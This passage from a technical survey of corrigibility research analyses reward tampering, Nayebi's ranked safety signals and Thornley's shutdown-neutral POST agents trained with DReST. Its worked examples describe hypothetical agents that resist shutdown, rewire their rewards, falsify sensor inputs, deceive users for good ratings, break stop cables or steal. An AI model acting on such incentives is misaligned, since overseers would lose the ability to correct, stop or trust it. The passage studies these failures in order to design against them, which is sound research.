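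Everitt and colleagues consider two other designs that let an agent plan for changes without resisting them. In direct learning, the agent treats what users tell it as evidence about a fixed reward function they have in mind, as in the off-switch game. Suppose the coach thinks the user is equally likely to want walking or sleep, and next week's setting will reveal which. Teaching walking this week and then following the user's choice is worth 20 if the user wants walking and 6 if the user wants sleep, an average of 13. Hiding the page and continuing with walking averages 9.5.

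But if the coach knew the answer now, its average would rise to 16, so it would give up to 3 points to find out, perhaps by pestering the user. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might even interrogate someone by force. If its designers had given it a wrong model of the user, it could also dismiss a genuine correction, as a robot in the off-switch game could.

The other design uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. If the coach had stayed silent, the user would have switched to sleep, so the coach gains nothing by persuading the user to reward messages. But if the coach's exercises injure the user's knee and the user responds by reducing the reward for walking, the coach may ignore the change, because a silent coach would not have caused the injury. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example depends on people making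 this kind of correction in response to harm that the agent has caused.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent could learn what the user wants but be change-blind about the learning process. If that process caused problems, the user could replace it with one that keeps the reward function fixed, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if people can see an agent's reward function and treat the agent differently as a result. For example, an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

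### False measurements

A change-blind coach would still attach the tracker to a paint shaker, because its present reward function counts whatever the tracker records. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the agent falsifies the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself. In one version of their grid, the agent can cover its camera with pictures of diamonds.

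One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes. A coach that put the tracker on the shaker would know that the user was still on the sofa, so it would get no reward. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

An agent's model is harder to interpret correctly when the agent keeps learning. Suppose the model uses the numbers (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that the user walked. After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behavior. A change-aware agent could have an incentive to resist learning in order to preserve its present model. A change-blind agent would not have this incentive, but its designers would have to keep updating the reward function to match its model.

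Even accurate beliefs don't help if the reward function rewards the wrong thing. A coaching agent might know that its user is truly satisfied and that flattery is the cause. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to choose a good reward function.

### Whether an adjustable reward makes an agent corrigible

An adjustable reward is not enough to make an agent corrigible. It lets the operator change the agent's goal, but the standard agent and the change-aware agent in the fitness example both had a reason to interfere with the change. A change-blind agent comes closer because it accepts goal updates. But it has no reason to repair a broken feedback channel, and it may deceive people if its current reward function rewards good ratings. It would still fall short of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set.

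Everitt and colleagues derived their results from diagrams and called for experiments in which tampering is possible. One such experiment could give all three kinds of agent a simulated user whose real wishes the experimenters know but never include in the reward. The agents would keep learning while the user changed the reward function. Interfering with a change would slightly reduce the agent's reward in some trials, and leave it the same or slightly increase it in others. The experimenters would also vary whether the change made future rewards easier or harder to earn. A corrigible agent would interfere no more often with changes that made rewards harder to earn than with changes that made them easier to earn.

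To test the dispute about debugging, the experimenters could penalize each kind of interference they noticed and then give the agent an opportunity to interfere in a new way. For example, they might train the coach not to hide the settings page and later give it the chance to persuade the user not to open it. They would repeat this with agents that plan further ahead. If interference returned and became harder to detect as planning improved, this would support Byrnes. If the agents did not interfere in the new way even when doing so would earn more reward, this would be evidence that ordinary corrections can generalize. The experimenters could also break the feedback channel and see whether the agent reported the fault when doing so earned no reward.

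## Separate reward signals ranked by priority

Designers could give an agent separate reward signals for honesty, keeping its off switch working, and other parts of corrigibility, and rank those signals above the reward for its task. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which also argues that a single reward cannot make an agent corrigible.

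### The impossibility result

Proposition 1 of the paper concerns decision problems with finitely many states, which the agent may observe only partially, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Every problem in the class contains three things:

- An action, OFF, ends the agent's activity. The reward is 0 forever after.
- An action, REWIRE, permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄. This constant is more than twice the highest reward the agent could otherwise get in one step.
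- Some states are catastrophic. People consider them harmful, but the reward function gives a positive reward in them.

The proposition states that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximizes can satisfy all the corrigibility requirements across this class.

Suppose γ is 0.9, ordinary work earns 1 per step and r̄ is 2.1. Working forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, REWIRE is worth 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21, and OFF is worth 0. Working for one more step before rewiring is worth 1 + 0.9 × 21 = 19.9, which is less than 21, so the agent rewires at once.

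Without REWIRE, the agent still prefers 10 to 0 and doesn't choose OFF. But nobody has ordered it to shut down in this comparison, and a corrigible agent shouldn't switch itself off unprompted. If an operator did give the order, designers could reward the agent for obeying, as utility indifference does. The proof excludes such a reward by setting the value of OFF to 0.

For the catastrophic states, the proof uses a separate problem in which a catastrophe leads to a new state that earns r̄/2 per step. If the catastrophe itself earns 1, this path is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 10.45, slightly more than ordinary work. REWIRE is not available in this problem, and an agent that had it would use it to earn 21 instead. The reward function wrongly counts a catastrophe as good, an error designers could correct if they recognized the catastrophe.

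The claim that no reward function works therefore depends mainly on REWIRE. Raising the other rewards doesn't help, because r̄ is always more than twice the highest of them. A penalty of 100 for rewiring would deter the agent when r̄ is 2.1 but not when it is 13, and r̄ has no upper limit. But the argument doesn't apply to a change-blind agent, which gains nothing by rewiring.

### Five signals and a ranking

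Nayebi proposes five signals, from highest to lowest priority:

- Deference (U₁) is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. It is −1 if the agent acts without approval or switches itself off.
- Switch access (U₂) is 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and falls toward −1 the more it changes that chance.
- Truthfulness (U₃) is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
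- Low impact (U₄) is 0 if the agent leaves a range of other measures unchanged, such as the power supply, and falls toward −1 the more it changes them.
- The task reward (U₅) lies between −B and B.

In a lexicographic ranking, a lower signal matters only when the options tie on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Nayebi approximates this with a weighted sum:

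U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions, where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

If B and c are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are large enough.

These weights can protect the stop cable, which the parcel cart would break by driving through the corridor. Suppose the task reward is 0.9 for the corridor and 0.81 for the yard, and the operator approves whatever the cart proposes.

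| Choice | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | U₅ | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor without asking | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.9 | −10.1 |
| Propose the corridor and deny the danger to the cable | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| Propose the corridor honestly | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Propose the yard | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.81 | 11.81 |
| Switch itself off | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

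Deference rules out both switching off and taking the corridor without asking. Switch access then rules out both proposals to use the corridor, which leaves the yard. If somebody buried the cable, the two honest proposals would tie on the four higher signals, and the cart would choose the corridor for its higher task reward. The safely interruptible cart and Hudson's transformed cart had no switch-access signal to give them a reason to spare the cable.

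A weighted sum can still trade safety for reward when the risk is small. If the corridor trip had only a 1% chance of breaking the cable, the switch and impact signals would each fall by 0.01. This would lower the weighted sum by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, less than the 0.09 that the corridor adds. The third condition prevents this by requiring α₄ to exceed 200 when impact penalties can be as small as 0.01. Under a strict ranking, by contrast, the task reward might never affect which action the agent chooses, because almost any action slightly changes the chance that a switch works.

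The weighted sum is also a single reward. The revised version of February 2026 acknowledges that the signals are "linearly combined" but states that the gaps between the weights keep Proposition 1 from applying. But the proposition makes no exception for large weights. With the weights above, the agent can earn at most 12 per step, or 120 in total when γ is 0.9. If it could rewrite the whole sum to 25 per step, it would. The later theorems avoid this problem because their game has no action that rewrites the sum. The revised version relies on designers to hard-code the signals and counts any change to them as an impact.

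### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 covers a single round of the off-switch game in which the robot and the operator know different things. Every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimizes impact, and only then pursues the task. In the proof, Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes acts without asking and replaces those actions with waiting. With the weights above, the replacement gains 14 from the deference signal and loses at most 13 from the others, so waiting always scores higher.

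This result holds no matter how often the operator makes mistakes, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game stops waiting for an unreliable operator. But an operator who approves everything will approve harmful actions too. Nayebi shows that the agent benefits people on average if the operator stops every action they expect to be worse than shutdown and shutdown itself does no harm on average.

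Theorem 2 allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned weighted sum, over every possible course of the game, and let ε_ctrl be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Then:

probability of failure ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

The agent fails if it doesn't wait, if it lies or if it has an avoidable impact. C depends on the margins by which the weights meet their conditions. In the example, these margins are 1, 3 and 1, so C = 1/1 + 1/3 + 1/1 = 7/3. The weights add up to 20, so an error of 0.001 in every signal could make the weighted sum wrong by 0.02. The bound on failure would then be about 19%, even with perfect planning.

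The paper's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. A signal that is wrong by 1 in one situation out of 10,000 and perfect everywhere else has a mean-squared error of only 0.0001, but the limit in the theorem would have to be at least 1.

### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to T rounds and to new agents that the first one creates, which must inherit its five signals. Each margin now has to be larger than:

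ε₀ = 2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

At a γ of 0.9, ε₀ is 18 times the sum in brackets. No margin can be more than twice that sum, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper's appendix states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 when c is 1, and proposes clipping the rewards for higher values of γ. But the 1/3 limit comes from treating the weights one at a time, although raising any of them also raises ε₀. Solving all the conditions together gives a limit of 1/11 for γ. Clipping the task reward can't fix this, because the other four weights alone make ε₀ too large.

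When γ is 0.9, the reward for deference can give the cart a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the operator is about to switch the cart off for good, and the cart could prevent this by breaking the cable without asking. If all signals are 0 after shutdown, waiting earns 11 now and nothing later. Breaking the cable loses 10.1 now, but the cart can then go back to honestly proposing the yard and earn 11.81 per round, worth about 106 after discounting.

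Designers could remove this incentive by giving no reward for good behavior and only penalizing violations. Breaking the cable would then lose 21.1 immediately and gain only about 7.3 from later deliveries. At a γ of 0.99, however, those deliveries would be worth about 80, so the penalties would have to be much larger. Nayebi leaves to future work how to adjust the weights automatically as γ approaches 1.

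Where Theorem 3 does apply, its bound on failure is:

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C′ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

C′ is C with ε₀ subtracted from each margin. The bound is proportional to the errors but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.09, the last factor exceeds 2.8 billion after ten rounds. Discounting causes this growth, because a policy can behave badly in a late round and still come very close to the best discounted total.

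The theorem also represents gradual loss of control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If none of the failures occurs, the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most 99.6%, which is almost no assurance.

### What nobody can verify

An attacker might overwrite the five signals, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs some other program and violates corrigibility only if that program finishes. A program that could always predict violations could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe.

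A checker can run the agent in a simulator for a limited number of steps and look for violations of corrigibility. Nayebi proves that this takes a manageable amount of computing time and needn't reveal private data. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter. It would normally pass an agent that violates corrigibility in 1% of runs, although the paper defines safety as a zero probability of violation.

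### When the environment supplies the reward

An experience-driven agent's environment supplies only U₅. Software could compute the deference signal from a log of proposals and approvals, but somebody would have to answer each proposal. This would be a heavy burden if the agent took thousands of actions a day, and it would slow learning by trial and error.

The other signals need information that a log doesn't contain. Switch access and low impact both compare the future result of the agent's action with what would have happened without it. The revised version suggests that separate monitors could estimate this baseline. For truthfulness, the original version suggests checking a language model's statements against retrieved documents. That would not work for a new discovery, because no document contains it yet.

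The agent could instead learn the ranking from the operator's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* independently argues that a shutdown order needs infinitely more weight than the task, but that such a weight is hard to learn from preference data. For example, an operator may choose obedience over every task worth up to 100. These choices fit a weight of 101 as well as an infinite one, and an agent that learned 101 would disobey if it later found a task worth 1,000. Nayebi's scheme avoids this problem only if designers set the weights themselves and limit the task reward to B.

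Errors in learned signals would also accumulate over a long life. If each decision had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 10,000 decisions would be 63%. The errors would probably not be independent, because the agent looks for the action with the highest score. If the impact signal does not detect one kind of damage and causing that damage earns task reward, the agent will keep causing it.

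Small effects can accumulate even when the signals are accurate. The revised version suggests that the impact signal could ignore changes below a threshold. If designers also applied a 1% threshold to switch access, the agent could take an action with a 0.5% chance of breaking the switch without penalty. After 200 such actions, the chance that the switch still worked would be 37%. The signals wouldn't measure the total effect, because they compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

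### Experiments with ranked rewards

Neither version of Nayebi's paper reports an experiment. The original called the framework "implementable", but the revised version does not, and it leaves methods for learning the signals to future work.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms for learning from ranked rewards in general. The algorithms maximize one reward signal, then a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. The researchers proved that the algorithms converge to policies that follow the ranking, and used them to impose safety constraints in experiments. *LPPG-RL* (2025) describes a method for continuous spaces that looks for policy updates compatible with the higher priorities, so designers don't have to choose weights. Either method could replace Nayebi's weighted sum with something closer to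 a true ranking, but designers would still have to supply accurate signals.

These methods may be harder to use in the real world than in a simulator, because an agent can't safely learn its priorities there by breaking them. It could first learn them from recorded data. *LexiSafe* (2026) takes this approach, but calls such uses of ranked learning "nascent and severely understudied". An agent that kept learning afterwards would also have to retain what it had learned about safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) requires safety only on average, and notes that a rule the agent must never break would require it never to forget safety-critical behavior. Nayebi's top-ranked signals are meant to work as rules the agent never breaks.

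## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Utility indifference balances the value of stopping against the value of carrying on, and Nayebi's ranking makes one outweigh the other. Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't compare the two. It would still pursue goals, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however much it achieved in either.

### Thornley's theorem

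In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These options differ only in the chance of a press, which might be 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Thornley proved that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers to be stopped.

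The proof rests on six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out in full:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favors a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- Shifting probability between two outcomes makes no difference to it if it is indifferent between them.
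- It predicts its own later choices and uses these predictions to judge its present options.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what happens as a result.

A reward maximizer meets the first four conditions because it ranks options by a single number. It meets the fifth if it plans ahead, and the sixth unless its reward includes a penalty or bonus for touching the button. The most obvious way to avoid the problem is to build an agent that has no preference between being stopped and continuing to run.

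Two further theorems suggest that such agents are rare. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will usually have a preference between stopping and carrying on. If both are worth 10, adding 0.01 to either makes the agent prefer it. An agent patient enough to be useful will also give up reward now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. If it earns 1 per step for as long as it runs, avoiding a certain shutdown after the present step is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

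### What a shutdown request tells the agent

Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores what an agent learns when somebody asks it to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, yet drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once a person asks, because the request is evidence that continuing could end badly, as in the off-switch game.

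This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the agent behaves differently because its preference has changed. Thorstad's other point does reject an assumption, because an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying an order and evading it, even if both led to the same result.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object to relying on agents to treat requests as evidence that they should stop. An agent will do so only if it already has the goal of serving the user, so designers would first have to solve the alignment problem. Thorstad thinks this requirement is too strong, because an agent that doesn't always do what people want can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as a disobedient dog doesn't eat its owner.

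Thornley and colleagues have the stronger argument in this exchange when the agent learns only from reward, because a disaster for people need not lower the agent's expected reward.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

A trajectory is a possible sequence of the agent's states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others with the same number of steps, but has no preference between trajectories with different numbers of steps.

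"Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it has to pick one, and it lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

The agent must still have no preference between runs of different lengths when one of them improves, even though an improvement would break a tie. Thornley's example is a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavors, which must have different scores. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. The customer would presumably stop choosing mint if someone added something awful to it, but a POST agent never prefers a longer run to a shorter one, however much the longer run improves.

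POST appeals to designers because an agent can satisfy it even if its other preferences are wrong. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips could satisfy POST. Thornley also expects POST to be easier to train than full alignment because it is a much simpler condition.

One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose out in a series of trades. It might swap a good long run for a short one, then swap the short one for a slightly worse long run. It would have done better to keep the original, so it might decide to complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley answers that it can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it. The agent must then remember its plan during a run, but it doesn't need to remember earlier runs.

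### From random choice to neutrality

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that agents wouldn't choose this way in the real world, where no action guarantees how long they will run. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely than complying does, but either way the agent could be shut down early or late. The agent is then choosing between two gambles over the same possible run lengths, and it can prefer one to the other.

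The next assumption is that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them. A customer who is happy to spin a wheel for the flavor has no reason to bribe the seller to bias it. An agent with no preference about how long it runs therefore never gives anything up to shift probability from one run length to another. Thornley calls this property neutrality and illustrates it with a paperclip maker that can use one paperclip's worth of effort to resist shutdown.

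| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so the neutral agent allows it.

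A stronger condition, Neutrality+, covers cases where one option is better for short runs and another for long ones. The agent chooses X over Y if:

sum over lengths of u(X | length) > sum over lengths of u(Y | length)

Here u(X | length) is the agent's expected utility from X if the run has that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent behaves as if it couldn't affect them. It can still give up an early reward for a larger later one. Suppose the run might last one step or two. Taking $1 at the first step yields $1 at either length, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Waiting for $3 at the second step yields nothing if the run lasts one step and $3 if it lasts two, for a total of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Designers can scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if early shutdowns were rare.

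The argument works only if resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off in some way. Otherwise, the agent might disable shutdown while pursuing its task. A paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site, and the parcel cart might break its own stop cable on the way to a delivery. Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. A neutral agent might also build other agents. Exact copies would be neutral too, and Thornley expects the agent to have trouble making capable agents that are not neutral.

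Neutral agents also share a weakness that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Before a coin toss, an agent could build a robot that blocks shutdown only if the toss goes well. Late shutdowns would then follow good tosses more often. In Thornley's example, the expected result given a late shutdown rises from 2.5 to 3.3, although the odds of the toss haven't changed. Thornley replies that building such a robot uses resources, and in the example the agent won't build it if doing so lowers the result by 1.

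### The DReST reward

To satisfy POST, an agent has to learn to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it. Thornley and colleagues train this with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which pays less each time the agent repeats a length. The agent goes through a series of short runs, called mini-episodes, in situations that look identical to it. In run number i of the series, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is:

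λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m gives a perfect short run the same reward as a perfect long one, before the discount.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs can be long or short, and the first ten were all long. The agent's reward for another perfect long run is 0.9^(10 − 5) = 0.59, while a perfect short run earns 0.9^(0 − 5) = 1.69. The agent gains by varying the length, but it neither sees nor remembers its earlier choices, so it can't follow a schedule and has to randomize. Over 32 perfect runs, always choosing the long one earns about 15.9, while tossing a fair coin earns 32.7 on average.

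Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy for any series of more than one run chooses between lengths with equal probability. The formula contradicts this for long series, because the bonus for a neglected length keeps growing. Over 32 runs, choosing by a fair coin is better, but over 64 runs, an agent that chooses one of the lengths only 30% of the time has an expected total reward of about 67.6, compared with 66.9 for the fair coin.

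Two measures show how well training has worked:

neutrality = − sum over lengths of P(length) × log₂ P(length)

usefulness = sum over lengths of P(length) × (average coins collected at that length ÷ most coins available at that length)

In one gridworld, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Without time discounting, an agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin has a neutrality of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum for two lengths. Its usefulness is 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1. An agent that always presses the button and takes the best coin also has a usefulness of 1, but its neutrality is 0. If an agent pressed the button half the time but collected no coins in short runs, its usefulness would fall to 0.5.

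Thornley and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, to train ten agents on this grid with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and 0.94.

Designers will often not know m, the most an agent could earn at each length. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues did not divide by m, and they varied one coin's value while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

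DReST needs a method that adjusts the policy directly, because standard value-based methods such as Q-learning cannot learn to choose options with particular probabilities. DReST therefore cannot use Q-learning, the algorithm with the strongest proofs of safe interruptibility.

### Tests on reinforcement learners

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks would carry this behavior over to new grids. They trained agents with the actor-critic methods PPO and A2C on 976 small gridworlds for 100 million steps, using series of 32 runs and a λ of 0.9. The agents had never seen the layouts of the 200 test grids, even rotated or reflected. The table shows averages over five training runs for each combination.

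| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

DReST raised usefulness on the test grids by 11% for PPO and 17% for A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely. In a grid with two lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one about 79% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with a moderate bias like this would still have no reason to give anything up to change the odds of each length.

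These grids don't test that argument. The agent always knows how long it will run once it has pressed the button or passed it by, so it never has to decide whether to give anything up to make a later shutdown more likely.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models with DReST and asked them whether they would accept lower scores for a better chance of running longer. They found that the order of the options had partly driven their earlier results, so in October 2026 they reran the tests with the options in random order. The models trained with DReST accepted lower scores in 66% to 93% of their answers, which was 5 to 20 percentage points less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

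### The reward a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad's second objection is that a neutral agent gives up too much reward. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that paying taxes wastes money whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that it could collect more by making its run longer. If a short run offered 1 coin and a long run offered 100, a neutral agent choosing evenly between them would average 50.5 coins while an ordinary agent would collect 100, and with other rewards the loss could be arbitrarily large.

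Thornley had considered a similar comparison and replied that the dodger's reasoning fails because the dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one. This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but the agent still loses the coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their measure of usefulness differ from the ordinary meaning of the word.

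Thornley's better reply is that a deployed agent can rarely choose outright how long it runs. It takes the chance of shutdown as given and can still invest for the future. But Thornley concedes that the agent may also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance that its operator then shuts it down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft only $3. A neutral agent steals anyway, because theft brings $1 more whether or not the operator shuts it down.

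Since the agent won't resist, the operator can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. Thornley sees this as the main benefit of the scheme, since designers get more than one attempt at getting the agent's other goals right. Retraining works for theft that somebody notices before it does lasting damage, but the threat of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent from anything.

These agents also needn't be indifferent to accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car hasn't been shut down in this sense. In one example, crossing a busy road immediately is worth 2 to a trash-collecting robot and waiting for a gap is worth 3, so a neutral robot waits.

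### Very unlikely lengths

Hudson also mentions the loss of performance, and adds that the method falls short of corrigibility because the agent acts as if it will survive a shutdown command even when its chance of surviving is tiny. Suppose the operator has sent a command that works 999,999 times in a million. The agent can store its samples safely, which is worth 1, or start a new experiment, which is worth 10 if the agent survives and nothing if it doesn't. Storing the samples is clearly better. But if the designers scaled the agent's utilities as though survival had a 99% chance, it values the experiment at 9.9. It doesn't resist the command, but it starts an experiment that will almost certainly be worth nothing instead of storing the samples.

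Designers can't avoid this by having the agent treat such small chances as zero, because the argument for neutrality depends on them. If complying made immediate shutdown certain while resisting left some chance of a later one, the two choices would no longer cover the same run lengths, and a POST agent would choose between them at random. Thornley argues that competent agents never assign a probability of zero, since no later evidence could correct it. But an agent that learned from simple counts could do so. After 1,000 shutdown commands that all worked, it would estimate its chance of surviving the next one as zero.

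### An agent with one unbroken life

DReST requires many runs that end, in situations that look the same each time, and the agent must be unable to tell which run lengths it chose before. Silver and Sutton's agent would meet none of these conditions, because it would have one long stream of experience, changing surroundings and a memory.

An agent's memory of its earlier choices would be enough to spoil the training. In a series of 32 runs, an agent with this memory can choose 16 long runs followed by 16 short ones and earn a reward of about 36.9, compared with 32.7 from choosing by a fair coin. It would then have a definite preference about length at every point in the series. Designers couldn't fix this by removing the agent's memory, because it needs to remember its plans to avoid losing out in a series of trades. Memory of choices and memory of plans are separate when an agent has many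 short runs, but not when it has only one run.

Continual learning can act as a memory even if the agent keeps no record of its choices. After several long runs, the reward for another one falls, so a fast learner would shift toward short runs and later back to long ones. Cullen and colleagues warn that the critic's estimates may oscillate for a related reason. Their agents still learned successfully, but an agent that adapts within a few runs would be more vulnerable to oscillation.

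Designers could divide the agent's operation into work sessions, end each one with a shutdown signal and treat the session's duration as the trajectory length. They would have to hide past durations from the agent, including any it could infer from clocks, logs or file dates. They would also have to regularly restart the count of how often each length has occurred, because over a long series of sessions DReST favors choosing some lengths more often than others. Even then, the agent would learn to be neutral only about when a session ends, after which it starts again and can earn more reward. It might still have a strong preference about permanent shutdown.

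Training with copies of the agent would avoid some of these problems. The designers could save the agent's current state, put 32 copies in the same simulated situation and apply DReST to their choices. No copy would know what the others had chosen, so the original could keep its memory. Cullen and colleagues already generate a language model's 32 answers to a prompt in parallel. For an experience-driven agent, this method would require a simulation realistic enough that what the agent learns there carries over to its actual work. It would also add a reward computed by the designers to the one from the environment.

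### Training before release

Ordinary reward after release would gradually undo DReST training done before release, although splitting the training this way would be simpler. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 3, the long run always yields more reward. Suppose a policy-gradient learner has one adjustable number for this choice and a learning rate of 0.1. If it starts with even odds and follows its average update, it chooses the long run 90% of the time after about 130 runs and 99% after about 1,100.

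The change could be slower where shutdown is rare, since an agent learns nothing from its own final shutdown. But whenever an action happened to delay a shutdown, the agent would keep earning reward, and ordinary learning would credit that action with the extra reward. In the paperclip example, resistance earns 1.8 on average and compliance 1.2, so continued training would favor resistance. Thornley's argument that POST agents can keep their incomplete preferences doesn't address this, because it concerns agents that might decide to revise their own preferences, whereas here the learning algorithm revises them.

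Designers could continue the DReST training with copies throughout the agent's life. If the agent plans with an explicit model, they could also build neutrality into its calculations. The planner would use a fixed chance of shutdown at each step, whatever its model predicted, and would estimate reward separately for each run length. This method follows from the definition of Neutrality+ and needs no random choice, so in principle it would suit agents that learn values instead of policies. It would not resolve the recklessness or Hudson's objection, and the model would have to distinguish the shutdown signal from everything else that can end a task.

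Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds would be enough for a first test. Researchers could take agents trained with DReST, switch them to ordinary reward and measure how quickly neutrality falls. They could then add a button that costs a coin to press and delays shutdown only some of the time. If the agents began paying to press it, training before release would not be enough to keep them neutral.

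## What continual learning does to the theorems

The interruption theorems apply to an agent that eventually settles on a policy in a world whose rules stay the same. An experience-driven agent would keep learning for years while its surroundings changed, so it might never settle on one. The results about single updates would still hold for such an agent, but those about the final policy would not.

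### Agents that never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if none of its best agents ever stops learning. Whether an agent has stopped learning is defined relative to a chosen set of policies, called a basis. For a neural network of a certain size, the basis could contain one policy for each possible setting of the network's weights. A learning agent switches between members of the basis as it gains experience. If it eventually acts like one member forever, it has stopped learning. Otherwise, it is a continual learning agent.

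Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues also proved that no program can decide in every case whether an agent will ever settle.

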